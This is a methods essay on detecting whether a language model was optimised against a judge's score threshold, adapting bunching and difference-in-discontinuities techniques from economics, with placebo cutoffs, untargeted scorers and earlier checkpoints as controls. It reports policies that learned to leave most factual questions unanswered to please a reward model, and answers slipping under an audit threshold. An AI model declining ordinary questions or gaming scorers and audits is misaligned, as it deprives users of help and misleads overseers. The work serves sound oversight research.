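# Testing whether a model was optimised against a score threshold: placebo cutoffs and untargeted scorers as controls

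## What a threshold-pressure test measures and why it needs a control

A threshold-pressure test is a statistical check on whether rewarding a language model for reaching a particular score changed what the model writes. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions and uses a second language model, the judge, to grade each answer from 0 to 1. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its grade is at least 0.70 and 0 otherwise. After training, an analyst has the judge grade ten thousand new answers and finds unusually many grades between 0.70 and 0.73. The reward may have caused this pile-up. But the judge may give 0.7 more often than nearby grades, or the questions may draw many answers of about that quality, and in either case the pile-up would have appeared without any threshold.

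The method comes from economics, where researchers have long looked for taxpayers clustering at the edges of tax brackets. Its use on language models is very recent, and there is little direct evidence. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, is the first to apply it to reinforcement learning.

### Why a step in reward leaves a mark

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. It can also come from a judge (a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions), a rubric, a classifier or a word count. The term "scorer" covers all of these. A cutoff is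 any value on a scorer's scale at which an analyst looks for a pile-up of scores, and the target cutoff is the one at which the training rule changed, here 0.70.

An ordinary reward equals the score, so a rise from 0.69 to 0.70 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.79 to 0.80. The threshold rule replaces these small increases with a single large one at 0.70. Answers scoring 0.40 and 0.69 both get no reward, and an answer scoring 0.95 gets no more than one scoring 0.70.

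A little mathematics shows what each kind of reward does to the distribution of scores. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, equal to a constant β times a measure of distance between the two models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a single prompt, write h₀(s) for the density of scores under the starting model and R(s) for the reward at score s. The policy that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty then has the score density

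$$h(s) \propto h_0(s)\, e^{R(s)/\beta}$$

If R rises smoothly, so does the exponential factor, and a distribution that had no break at 0.70 before training has none afterwards. If R steps from 0 to 1 at 0.70, the factor is 1 below the step and e^(1/β) above it, so the density jumps at 0.70.

The formula multiplies the probability of every score above the step by the same factor, so it doesn't by itself explain why outputs should gather just past the step. One reason is that the added outputs mostly get scores that were already common in the starting model, and if that model's scores thin out above 0.70, the most common scores past the step are the ones just above it. A second reason is plausible, though the formula doesn't prove it. Real training runs stop short of the ideal optimum, and a small change to an answer, such as adding one example, will raise a score from 0.67 to 0.71 far more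 often than to 0.95. Both changes get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the larger one. "Threshold pressure" refers to both this incentive and its effect on outputs.

### How economists count a pile-up

Economists call a pile-up at a policy threshold bunching. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, searched United States tax returns for bunching at kinks, which are incomes where the tax rate on the next dollar changes. He found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-earning workers, but only among the self-employed. He also found some at the income where tax liability begins, but none at any other kink. A threshold that ought to matter can therefore produce no visible bunching, so finding none at 0.70 would not prove that the reward had no effect.

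Kleven and Waseem used Pakistani tax records to study a harsher kind of threshold, the notch, where the tax bill itself jumps (*Behavioral Responses to Notches*, 2012; published in 2013 as *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*). When a self-employed Pakistani's income passed 300,000 rupees, the tax rate on all of it rose by 2.5 percentage points, so one extra rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees to the bill. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp bunching just below every notch and too few taxpayers just above it.

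A reward that switches on at 0.70 is also a notch, with the sides swapped. Because the payoff rises at the line, outputs move from below it to just above it, so the pile-up is above the line and any hollow is below. Kleven and Waseem mention this mirror case, in which tax falls at the cutoff, and warn that their formula for how strongly people respond would have to be rederived for it. Their method of counting the pile-up does not need a new derivation.

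The count goes as follows. The analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, say 0.01 wide, and records the number of outputs n_j in each bin j, whose midpoint is s_j. Next the analyst marks off an excluded range X around the cutoff, wide enough to take in both the pile-up and the hollow that the movers left behind, for instance from 0.65 to 0.73. A smooth curve, fitted only to the bins outside that range, then supplies the missing stretch. Kleven and Waseem, extending a procedure of Chetty and colleagues from 2011, write this as one regression:

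$$n_j = \sum_{i=0}^{p} a_i\, s_j^{\,i} + \sum_{k \in X} g_k\, \mathbf{1}[j=k] + e_j$$

The first sum is a polynomial of degree p. The second gives each excluded bin its own constant, so the regression fits those bins perfectly and they don't affect the polynomial. The last term is the error. The expected count for each bin, n̂_j, is the value of the fitted polynomial without the g terms. These expected counts estimate the counterfactual density, which is the distribution of scores that would have appeared without threshold pressure.

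The pile-up itself is counted in the window W, the narrow range on the favoured side of the cutoff, here from 0.70 to 0.73. Excess mass is the observed number in the window minus the expected number, divided by the expected number:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{j \in W} n_j - \sum_{j \in W} \hat n_j}{\sum_{j \in W} \hat n_j}$$

In an invented example, the curve predicts 210, 200 and 190 outputs in the window's three bins, 600 in all, and the analyst observes 290, 230 and 200, or 720 in all. The excess mass, E, is 120/600, or 20%. Economists often report a different ratio, so anyone comparing figures across papers should check which one each paper uses. Kleven and Waseem divide the surplus by the average expected count per bin, which here gives 120/200, or 0.6. Dividing the same window into finer bins increases this ratio but not E.

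The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a blog guide for newcomers to the method, sets out the two assumptions behind the procedure. Movers must go in only one direction and not far, and the distribution without the threshold must be regular enough that a curve fitted to the outer bins also holds in the gap. According to the guide, the second assumption may be fairly strong. Applying it also takes a good deal of judgement. Kleven and Waseem choose the degree of the polynomial and the excluded range so that the resulting curve "looks credible", and then try alternatives. In *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, Song (2024) applied the usual polynomial method with different degrees to the same tax data that Saez had used. As the degree rose from 7 to 10, the estimated responsiveness of income to tax fell from 0.44 to 0.30.

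### The test for a jump in density

A second tool answers a narrower question, though writers sometimes confuse it with the first. It comes from regression-discontinuity studies, which compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as counties that barely qualified for a grant and counties that barely missed it. The comparison is unreliable if the cases can choose their side, so in 2008 McCrary proposed a test of whether the density of the score is continuous at the cutoff. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2022) recounts that his version needed two separate smoothing choices, and that in 2020 Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma introduced an estimator that needs one and behaves better near the cutoff. A simpler binomial version counts the cases in a small interval on each side of the cutoff and calculates how probable such a split would be by chance.

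It makes sense to compute both the density test and the excess mass, because they can disagree. The density test compares the density just below and just above the threshold, while excess mass measures an area. A judge that samples its replies may grade the same answer 0.69 once and 0.71 the next time. Re-scoring a batch of outputs with such a judge smears a sharp edge across both sides of 0.70, so the jump fades but a broad surplus remains. If training has come close to the optimum in the formula above, the density steps up at 0.70 and stays up across the whole favoured side, which breaches the assumption that movers do not go far. The jump is then clear, but the excess mass is underestimated because the polynomial is fitted to the raised bins beyond the window as if they were normal.

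Neither tool identifies a cause. A judge with a fondness for 0.70 produces a jump in density there, and excess mass too.

### Why one distribution cannot settle the matter

At least two explanations fit the 720 outputs in the window. Training may have raised 120 of them from below the threshold, while the other 600 would have been there anyway. Or the judge may have always given scores in that range unusually often, so that all 720 would have been there without training. Both explanations predict the same count in every bin of the histogram, so collecting a million outputs instead of ten thousand would make the 20% estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish between them.

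The polynomial fit appears to support the first account only because a polynomial of modest degree cannot bend sharply enough to have a narrow bump at 0.70. The analyst therefore ruled out the second account by choosing that curve. If the counterfactual density may take any shape, one can always set it equal to the observed density and conclude that there was no threshold pressure.

*Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2022) gives a formal version of this problem. It shows that a kink alone cannot determine how responsive taxpayers are if the distribution of their underlying earning ability can take any continuous shape, because for every level of responsiveness some distribution of ability reproduces the observed incomes. Blomquist and co-authors had proved this earlier and published it in 2021. In practice, the estimates can differ considerably. For married,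 self-employed Americans, the traditional method estimates responsiveness at 0.77, while the method of Bertanha and colleagues that limits only how steep the ability distribution may be allows values as low as 0.48.

This result applies to a reward step only with qualification, because the theorem concerns kinks and a reward step is a notch. Bertanha and colleagues show that responsiveness can be recovered from a notch. Their method relies on a gap in the distribution, a range of incomes on the wrong side of the threshold that no rational taxpayer would choose. A language model is unlikely to leave a clean gap below 0.70, because its policy samples answers at random and cannot place a score exactly. Even among taxpayers, the gap does not appear. Kleven and Waseem found that 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed with incomes just above the notches stayed there, even though earning less would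 have left them with more money and more free time.

A threshold-pressure test is mainly meant to detect whether there was any response to the threshold, which may be easier than measuring how strong the response was. In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff accepts that bunching in tax data is compelling evidence of some response, provided that the distribution would have been smooth under a smooth tax schedule. That assumption is often reasonable for annual incomes in a large population, but it is in doubt for a language model's scores.

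### Pile-ups with other causes

An artefact is a pile-up caused by something other than threshold pressure. The candidate artefacts below follow from how scores are produced. The size of each varies between scorers, so an analyst has to measure it on the scorer in use.

A tendency to give round numbers is the most obvious other reason that scores might bunch at a threshold. A judge that writes its grade as text may well produce 0.7 or 0.75 far more often than 0.69 or 0.74. Almost 60 percent of the self-employed taxpayers whom Kleven and Waseem studied reported an income in even thousands, although round figures brought no tax advantage. The notches in the Pakistani tax schedule were also at round numbers, so a naive count would have attributed bunching caused by poor bookkeeping to the tax system. Developers tend to choose round thresholds too, so the target cutoff is often where a judge's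 scores would be most likely to bunch anyway.

Coarse rubrics make the problem worse. A rubric with ten yes-or-no items of equal weight can return only eleven different scores, and every answer that meets seven items gets exactly 0.70. The scores pile up at those eleven values, so a smooth curve fitted through them means little. Cattaneo and Titiunik make a related point about regression-discontinuity estimates on such scores: the effective sample size is the number of distinct values, however many cases share each one. By that count, ten thousand answers graded with this rubric may amount to only eleven observations.

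Clusters of similar prompts can also produce a lump in the scores. If five hundred prompts are near-copies of one arithmetic exercise, the answers will be alike and their grades will bunch together, wherever on the scale they fall. If those prompts are added between two measurements, the lump will look new. Training can also create clusters without any threshold. Wang and colleagues trained some policies against a reward model that favoured displays of diligence, and these policies learned to leave most plain factual questions unanswered (67% in one group of runs and 98% in another), typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Responses that similar would probably receive similar scores. A lump of them just above a cutoff would reflect what the scorer rewards in general rather than any effect of the cutoff.

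The general rise in scores that training is supposed to produce can also create an artefact, even without irregularities in the scorer or the prompts. Suppose the grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, and training on a smooth reward lifts the average from 0.55 to 0.70. The share of outputs between 0.70 and 0.73 then rises from about 3% to about 12%. Someone who only compared that share before and after training would see it nearly quadruple, and might blame a threshold that never existed. The polynomial gives some protection, because a broad hump raises the neighbouring bins along with the window. The protection weakens as the hump gets narrower, because a low-degree polynomial fits below the top of a narrow peak and the test counts the difference as excess mass.

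### Three controls

Correcting for all of this requires a second measurement that has the same artefacts but not the pressure. The World Bank's guide similarly concludes from the work of Blomquist and co-authors that, without the regularity assumption, an analyst needs an additional source of variation. There are three natural places to find one.

An analyst can repeat the count on the same scorer at a placebo cutoff, one that had no effect in training. If the judge tends to give round scores, 0.60 and 0.80 should also show surpluses. Kleven and Waseem handled rounding this way. They used the bunching at comparable round incomes that were not notches to predict how much bunching would remain at a notch without the tax jump.

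The analyst can also keep the outputs and change the scorer. An untargeted scorer is one that wasn't used to train the model, filter its data or choose which version to keep. A lump caused by five hundred near-identical answers may well appear on such a scorer too, at whatever score it gives them, but a lump caused by optimising for 0.70 on one particular judge should be smaller or absent.

The third control is a run or a checkpoint (a saved state of a model at one point in training) that never faced the threshold, scored by the same judge on the same prompts. A 2008 tax reform in Pakistan allowed a similar comparison. It in effect replaced the notches in the wage earners' tax schedule with kinks at higher incomes, and the bunching at the old lines disappeared. This would be hard to explain if rounding or some quirk of the wage distribution had caused the bunching. With any of the three controls,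 the quantity of interest is the excess mass at 0.70 minus the excess mass in the control.

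## Computing the difference between the target and its control

Subtracting the control's excess mass from the target's isolates threshold pressure only if both cutoffs had equal artefacts before training, and often they don't. For example, a judge may return 0.70 (the target) more often than 0.60 (the control) regardless of what the model writes. The excess at 0.70 is then larger even before training, and a single subtraction would include that difference in the estimate of threshold pressure. To correct for this, an evaluator can measure both excesses on a checkpoint from before the threshold reward and one from after it, then compare how much each changed.

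### The estimator

The earlier checkpoint should be the last one saved before the developer switched on the threshold reward. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts under the same sampling settings, and the same version of the judge grades all the answers. Suppose the control is a placebo cutoff at 0.60. The calculation has four steps.

1. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, compute the excess mass at 0.70, which is the surplus in the window divided by the expected number. Call it E_T0.
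2. On the same answers, compute the excess mass at 0.60, using the same bin width, window width and polynomial degree. Both fits should leave out the bins around both cutoffs, because a pile-up at 0.70 would otherwise distort the curve that supplies the expected counts at 0.60. Call the result E_C0.
3. Repeat both calculations on the later checkpoint's answers without changing any setting. Call the results E_T1 and E_C1.
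4. Subtract the change at the control from the change at the target:

$$D = (E_{T1} - E_{T0}) - (E_{C1} - E_{C0})$$

The double difference, D, is in percentage points of the expected count. The settings must stay fixed across all four fits because excess mass depends on them, as Song's results with different polynomials showed. Retuning the curve for each fit could produce a difference without any change in the answers.

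Here is an invented example.

| | Expected in window | Observed in window | Excess mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, before training | 900 | 981 | 9% |
| Target, after training | 1,000 | 1,180 | 18% |
| Placebo, before training | 1,100 | 1,177 | 7% |
| Placebo, after training | 1,200 | 1,296 | 8% |

The excess rose by 9 points at the target and by 1 point at the placebo, so D is 8 points, or 80 answers when 1,000 are expected. Threshold pressure therefore accounts for an estimated 80 of the 180 surplus answers in the target window after training. Another 90 correspond to the 9% surplus that existed before training, and the remaining 10 to the one-point rise that also occurred at the placebo.

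### What the subtraction assumes

Each of the four excess masses mixes three things. For cutoff g (T for the target, C for the control) at checkpoint t (0 for before, 1 for after), write

$$E_{gt} = P_{gt} + A_{gt} + e_{gt}$$

P is the part that threshold pressure causes, A is the artefact, and e is sampling noise, which would come out differently if the model answered the same prompts again. The earlier checkpoint never met the threshold reward, so P_T0 and P_C0 are both zero. Putting the four sums into the formula for D gives

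$$D = P_{T1} - P_{C1} + \big[(A_{T1} - A_{T0}) - (A_{C1} - A_{C0})\big] + \text{noise}$$

The analyst wants P_T1 alone. The noise roughly averages out over repeated samples, so D is right on average under two conditions:

- Threshold pressure did not affect the control, so that P_C1 is zero.
- The artefact changed by the same amount at the target as at the control, so that the square bracket is zero.

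The artefacts can be any size. In the example they were 9% at the target and 7% at the placebo before training, and this two-point gap does not bias the result if it would have stayed the same without the threshold. Nobody can observe whether it would have, because the target's excess after training contains both P_T1 and A_T1. Separating them with only two checkpoints requires assuming that the target's artefact changed by as much as the control's.

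### Which way the estimate errs

If threshold pressure also raises the excess at the control (leakage), D is too low. If the threshold reward caused the one-point rise at the placebo in the example, the correct figure would be 9 points, but D is 8. The underestimate can be much larger with an untargeted scorer as the control, because scores from a second judge that rewards the same features as the training judge may have most of the same pile-up. In the extreme case, D is zero even though the pressure was strong.

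Pressure can also lower the excess at the control, which makes D too high. Some of the answers that training lifted past 0.70 may have come from the placebo's window, between 0.60 and 0.63. If losing them lowered the placebo's excess by 3 points, subtracting that fall adds 3 points to D, because the same answers are counted both where they arrived and where they left.

If the artefact grew more at the target than at the control, D is too high. This could happen if training made the answers to many prompts nearly identical and the judge happened to score those answers 0.71. If the artefact rose by 5 points at the target and by 1 at the placebo, half of the 8 points in the example would have nothing to do with the threshold. If the artefact grew more at the control, D is too low and may even be negative. A reward for crossing a line shouldn't leave fewer answers just past it, so a clearly negative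 D suggests that one of the conditions has failed.

An analyst who knows that the artefact is more changeable at one cutoff than at the other can weight the control's difference before subtracting it. *Placebo Discontinuity Design* (Singh and Stewart, 2025) uses a weighted subtraction for a related problem. In its leading example, a school must split any year group of more than 40 pupils into smaller classes. Skilled administrators may enrol just enough children to pass 40, so test scores can jump there for reasons other than class size. Singh and Stewart take the jump in the previous year's scores, which this year's class sizes cannot have affected, multiply it by an estimated weight, and subtract the result from the jump in this year's scores.

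Suppose checkpoints from before the threshold reward show that the artefact in a model's scores at 0.70 moves by two points whenever the one at 0.60 moves by one. The analyst would then subtract twice the placebo's change, and D in the example would fall from 8 points to 7. However, a reliable weight is hard to estimate. Singh and Stewart estimate theirs using a further variable, the number of children whose birth dates let them move between year groups, and a training run has no obvious equivalent. A weight estimated from a handful of checkpoints could be little better than a guess.

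### Why proportions and not counts

If a judge rounds a fixed share of nearby grades to 0.70, the surplus of answers at 0.70 is proportional to the number that deserve about that score. Training shifts the whole distribution of scores, so this number can change a lot, and it can rise at one cutoff while falling at another.

Take another invented case, with no threshold pressure at all and a constant artefact of 10%. Training raises the expected count at the target from 400 to 1,200 and lowers it at the placebo from 1,200 to 800. The surplus goes from 40 to 120 answers at the target and from 120 to 80 at the placebo. A double difference in counts is 80 minus −40, or 120 answers, all of them spurious. In proportions every excess is 10% and D is zero. (In the main example a double difference in counts gives 99 − 19 = 80 answers, the same as 8% of 1,000, but that is a coincidence.)

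Proportions are the wrong scale for an artefact of fixed size, and counts would be better. If sixty near-copies of one prompt always score 0.71, they equal 10% of an expected count of 600 but only 5% of an expected count of 1,200. The excess appears to fall by 5 points although the number of copies hasn't changed, and this would hide 5 points of real pressure. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of artefact is present should compute D both ways and investigate if the answers differ much.

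The pressure effect can also be computed by dividing ratios instead of subtracting excesses, which is the natural choice if the artefact and the pressure each multiply the number of answers in the window. The ratio of observed to expected answers rose from 1.09 to 1.18 at the target and from 1.07 to 1.08 at the placebo. Dividing the first rise by the second gives (1.18/1.09)/(1.08/1.07), or about 1.073. This is a pressure effect of 7.3%, compared with 8% from subtraction. The two results are close here because the excesses are small, but they differ more as the excesses grow.

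### What is lost without a pre-training checkpoint

People outside a company often have only the finished model. They can still compare the target with the control after training, which in the example gives 18% minus 8%, or 10 points. This single difference is correct only if the artefacts at the two cutoffs were the same size, a much stronger requirement than that they changed by the same amount. In the example their sizes differed, so the estimate is 2 points higher than the double difference. Someone who has both checkpoints but no control gets 9 points, which includes the drift that also occurred at the placebo.

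The comparison also depends on which earlier checkpoint the analyst has. If only the base model is available, the "before" and "after" measurements differ by everything the developer did in between, including all instruction training. The answers will have changed in length, format and tone, and a judge's scoring habits may affect their scores differently. The further apart the two checkpoints are, the harder it is to defend the assumption that the artefact changed equally at both cutoffs. If the developer can do a second run from the same starting point, with the same number of steps and a smooth reward, its score distribution is a better substitute for the "before" measurement.

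### Where the double difference comes from

The idea of subtracting one break at a threshold from another comes from research on local government. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016), in *Do Fiscal Rules Matter?*, studied whether Italy's national limits on municipal deficits had any effect. In 1999 the government limited how fast each municipality's deficit could grow, net of transfers and debt service, and in 2001 it lifted the limit for places with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants. After 2001, a difference in deficits between towns just below and just above 5,000 could come from either the limit or the mayor's salary, which also rises at 5,000, from 2,169 to 2,789 euros a month.

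The salary rule was much older than the reform, so Grembi and his co-authors could measure its effect on its own. Writing Y for the average outcome close to the threshold, their estimator is

$$\hat\tau = (Y_{\text{below}} - Y_{\text{above}})_{\text{after}} - (Y_{\text{below}} - Y_{\text{above}})_{\text{before}}$$

The salary affects both brackets, so its effect cancels if it stayed constant over time. Grembi and colleagues called this design "difference-in-discontinuities". They found that lifting the limit raised deficits by about 20 euros per inhabitant, or 2% of the total budget.

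A constant confounder is plausible for a long-standing salary scale, but less so for a judge's habits, because training changes the answers the judge sees. *Regression Discontinuity Designs Based on Population Thresholds* (Eggers, Freier and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the Italian design, which it calls longitudinal, from a cross-sectional one. The cross-sectional design uses a comparison from another threshold or region, where the confounding policies also change but the policy of interest doesn't. The estimator D combines the two designs by measuring the change at the target over time, then comparing it across cutoffs by subtracting the change at a placebo cutoff. D therefore allows the artefact to change during training, as long as it changes equally at both cutoffs.

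Grembi and colleagues also note that their estimate strictly applies only to towns with poorly paid mayors, since those are the towns where the limit was lifted. Extending it to other towns requires that the two policies do not interact. Pressure and artefacts can interact too. If a judge tends to round 0.68 up to 0.70, a model needs less improvement to earn the reward, so more answers will reach the threshold than under a judge that doesn't round. The double difference then measures the effect of the reward with that judge, and the effect might be smaller or larger with another judge that has the same threshold.

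### Checking the assumption and allowing for its failure

Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2026) show in *Difference-in-Discontinuities* that the Italian design's estimation error equals the error in the "after" jump minus the error in the "before" jump. The same arithmetic applies to fitting a curve around 0.70. Suppose the polynomial makes the excess look 3 points too large after training. If it also makes the excess look 2 points too large before training, the estimated change is wrong by only 1 point. If it instead makes the earlier excess look 2 points too small, the estimated change is wrong by 5 points, and the analyst would have done better to ignore the earlier checkpoint. Training can create such a mismatch by squeezing scores into a narrower peak, which a polynomial fits badly.

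Picchetti and colleagues also ran simulations in which the true effect was zero but a confounding policy operated at the threshold. The ordinary comparison of the two sides after the reform was off by about 1.04 on average, and the double difference by about 0.002. The double difference did equally well when the relationship between the outcome and the running variable changed shape between the two periods. These simulations assumed a confounder with a constant effect, so they show that the estimator works when its main assumption is true, but not how often that assumption is true.

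Data from several periods before the reform can partly test it, because the break at the threshold should be the same in all of them. Picchetti and colleagues applied this test to the Italian towns for 1998 to 2000. They rejected stability for taxes (p-values between 0.01 and 0.05) but found no sign of instability for deficits and the fiscal gap that the law targeted (p-values between 0.74 and 0.87). The deficit result of Grembi and colleagues is therefore better supported than their finding that taxes fell. The printed regression compares the change in slope at the threshold, but anyone adapting the test will usually want to compare the jump.

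For a language model, the corresponding check uses several checkpoints from before the threshold reward was introduced. At each one, the analyst computes the excess at the target minus the excess at the control. A later change of 8 points in this gap is weak evidence if the gap varied by 5 points across those checkpoints, and much stronger evidence if it varied by no more than a point. Even then, a gap that was stable under one reward could still change under the next for reasons unrelated to the threshold.

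Where the assumption is doubtful, Picchetti and colleagues suggest asking how badly it would have to fail to overturn the conclusion. If the confounder's effect may have changed by up to c, the true effect could be anywhere within c of the estimate. The breakdown value is the largest c for which the conclusion still holds. In the invented example, ignoring sampling noise, we can still conclude that there was some positive pressure unless the artefact grew at least 8 points more at the target than at the placebo. An analyst can compare that number with the changes seen before the threshold reward.

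### From average outcomes to densities

In the Italian design, Grembi and colleagues compare the average deficit of towns on either side of a threshold, which requires that towns not choose their side. They therefore checked whether the jump in the density of towns at 5,000 had changed after the reform, and found no difference. Such a change would have been a warning sign for their comparison, but it is the result that a threshold-pressure test measures. The proofs for difference-in-discontinuities also do not carry over directly, because they treat each unit's position relative to the threshold as given, whereas training moves the scores.

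Economists call subtracting one bunching estimate from another difference-in-bunching. Kleven and Waseem's correction for rounding follows the same logic, and Kleven later reviewed the wider bunching literature in 2016. Eggers and colleagues found that the density of Italian municipalities was almost four times as high just above the official population thresholds as just below them, because towns had reasons to report a few more inhabitants. They found no jump in Italy, France or Germany at placebo thresholds, where no policy changed.

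Lu, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching*, state precisely how similar two densities must be for one to serve as the other's control. Let h_T(x) be the density that the group facing the threshold would have had without it, and h_P(x) the density of a placebo group that doesn't face it. In a range around the threshold they require

$$h_T(x) - h_P(x) = a + b\,x$$

The two densities may differ in level (a) and in slope (b), but any bump, jump or bend must appear in both. Lu and his co-authors call this a local parallel-shape condition. The condition fails if the target has an artefact that the control lacks, such as a cluster of similar answers that happens to fall just above 0.70.

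They estimate a and b from the side of the threshold where the policy changes nothing, and extend the straight line to the other side. The expected counts are the placebo density plus this line. This improves on fitting a polynomial to the affected distribution alone, because the expected shape near the threshold comes from observed data and an analyst can test the assumption. Away from the threshold, the difference between the two densities should look like a straight line, and the estimate should not depend much on which placebo group supplies the shape.

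Their placebo group consists of different people at the same threshold, so the closest equivalent for a language model is the earlier checkpoint's score distribution around 0.70. A placebo cutoff can also serve as the control if the analyst aligns the two ranges by distance from their cutoffs, comparing the scores around 0.60 with those around 0.70. The method transfers less well to language models in one respect, because patients' incentives don't change below an insurance cap, whereas training affects scores on both sides of a threshold. Answers leave the bins just under 0.70, and when training is close to its optimum, all the scores below the threshold become less common by the same factor. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the density, well below the cutoff, partly corrects for this, because an equal fractional loss then becomes a constant difference in level. This is exact only for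 answers to a single prompt.

Lu and colleagues note that the expected count already includes spikes at round numbers if the analyst uses the placebo density as observed. Smoothing the density with a curve removes those spikes from the expected count, which inflates the surplus. Their remedy is to add terms for round numbers to the fitted curve, either as multiples of the local density or as fixed additions, which is the same choice as the one between proportions and counts.

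### The insurance cap that lapsed

Lu and colleagues applied the method to a Chinese health-insurance scheme with about 40 million outpatient visits over two years in one prefecture. Patients paid 50 to 60 percent of their bills until their eligible spending reached an annual cap, and the full price after that. The cap was 600 yuan in 2011 and 800 in 2012. Urban employees, who belonged to another scheme with far higher caps, served as the placebo group.

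In 2012 spending bunched sharply at the cap of 800 yuan. Lu and colleagues estimate that the patients who cut back furthest to stay within the cap would otherwise have spent about 974 yuan, a response of 174 yuan with a standard error of 3. Other ways of fitting the curve gave responses between 174 and 198 yuan. They then ran the same procedure on the 2012 data at two other amounts. The estimated response was 1 yuan at 600 yuan, the previous year's cap, and 5 yuan at 650 yuan, which had never been a cap.

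These near-zero figures make it hard to argue that the fitting procedure created the response at 800. Both 600 and 650 are round numbers, so the results also suggest that patients' annual spending hardly bunches at round numbers and that the control had little to remove. A judge's scores may bunch much more at round grades, and the insurance data do not show how well the method would correct for that.

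A lapsed threshold is also a safer placebo for patients than for a language model. Each patient's eligible spending resets to zero every January, so last year's cap need not affect this year's total. A model's weights, however, carry over between training stages. If a developer rewarded answers for reaching 0.60 in an early stage and 0.70 in a later one, scores could still pile up at 0.60 long after the first reward had ended.

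## Choosing placebo cutoffs

A placebo cutoff can fail for reasons other than a leftover effect from an earlier reward. It needs the same scoring artefacts as the target cutoff but none of the optimisation pressure, and these requirements conflict. Scores near 0.70 resemble those at 0.70 in most respects, but the threshold reward has changed them too. Scores further away are less likely to be affected by the reward, but the judge may treat them differently. The first rule below disqualifies any value that fails it, while analysts can usually meet the last only in part.

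### Rules for selecting a value

A placebo value must be one that the developer has never used in a reward, filter, report or prompt. Filters, reports and prompts can have the same effect as a reward. If a developer keeps only answers graded 0.60 or higher for the next round of training, the model learns from a set of scores cut off at 0.60. If a team reports the share of answers above 0.80 every week and keeps the checkpoint with the highest share, it selects for answers that just pass 0.80. A prompt that asks for answers scoring at least 0.60 may lead the model to stop there. Cattaneo and Titiunik point out that the economists' version of the test likewise assumes that no other policy changes at the placebo value. To check that a placebo value is unused, an analyst needs a list of every number that the developer has compared with a score, which an outsider will rarely get.

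A placebo cutoff should be as round a number as the target. For a target of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80 are suitable but 0.67 is not, because a judge that rounds its grades turns some 0.67s into 0.70s. If the answers change during training in a way that makes the judge round more often, the excess rises at 0.70 and falls at 0.67, so a double difference between the two counts the same rounding twice. At 0.60 the excess would rise too, and most of the error would cancel. Some values are special for reasons other than their number of digits, such as 0.50, which is the middle of the scale. A histogram from before the threshold reward shows which scores the judge gives unusually often, and the best placebos are those whose spikes at that stage are about as large as the target's.

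The placebo's window and the bins used to fit the curve must avoid both the pile-up at the target and the hole the movers left. In the running example, the pile-up extends from 0.70 to 0.73 and the hole from 0.65 to 0.70. A placebo window inside the pile-up would make the estimate of pressure too low, and one inside the hole would make it too high. *A Permutation Test and Estimation Alternatives for the Regression Kink Design* (Ganong and Jäger, 2014) keeps every placebo at least one bandwidth away from the real threshold, where the bandwidth is how far on either side an estimate draws its data. This prevents any placebo estimate from mixing data from both sides of the real threshold. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2019) does the same by using only cases above the real cutoff for placebos above it, and only cases below it for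 placebos below. For a placebo at 0.80, the analyst would fit the curve only to scores above 0.73. The hole can be wider than it looks, and comparing histograms from before and after the threshold reward shows roughly where it begins. If it reaches down to 0.60, the placebos have to come from above the target.

Finally, the density of scores should have a similar slope and curvature at the placebo and at the target, so that the polynomial errs by a similar amount at both. This is hard to achieve when the placebos must be round values. Suppose the grades follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.10. From one bin of 0.01 to the next, the density falls by about 5% at 0.60, 14% at 0.70 and 22% at 0.80. Averaging the placebos at 0.60 and 0.80 gives a slope much closer to the target's at 0.70 than either has alone. But the placebo at 0.80 is less reliable because few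 answers score that high. Out of ten thousand answers, about 970 fall in the window from 0.60 to 0.63, 310 in the target's window, and 37 in the window from 0.80 to 0.83.

Matching the shape is hardest when a developer has put the threshold at a tail percentile, as Wang and colleagues did in one experiment. They audited an answer whenever its score from the reward model used in training exceeded its score from a second reward model by more than a fixed margin, chosen so that the audit would catch 5% of the starting model's answers. Answers below the threshold escape the audit, so the favoured side is the lower one. On a bell curve, this threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, where the density is falling but levelling out. Within one standard deviation of the mean, the density curves the other way, so a placebo near the middle is a poor match. A placebo at the 97.5th percentile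 has roughly the right shape but little more than half as many answers around it.

Percentile thresholds are useful because they rarely fall on round numbers. But for a target so far into the tail, it is probably better to keep the same cutoff and test it on a different training run, such as one that used random audits and so had no threshold there.

### Thresholds from other runs and other times

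The strongest placebos are real thresholds that applied elsewhere. Developers prefer round numbers, familiar pass marks and values that a reasonable share of answers can reach, and each of these preferences may introduce an artefact. A threshold that the same developer chose for another run probably has those artefacts, while a value that nobody chose may not.

The rule against values that have entered a reward applies only to the history of the model under test. Suppose a developer trains two copies of one starting model, rewarding one at 0.70 and the other at 0.80. Each copy's threshold is then a placebo for the other copy. A retired threshold also works if the developer has since restarted from weights that were never trained against it. No restart is needed for a future threshold, because if the developer plans to raise the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 next month, this month's checkpoints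 cannot have adapted to 0.80.

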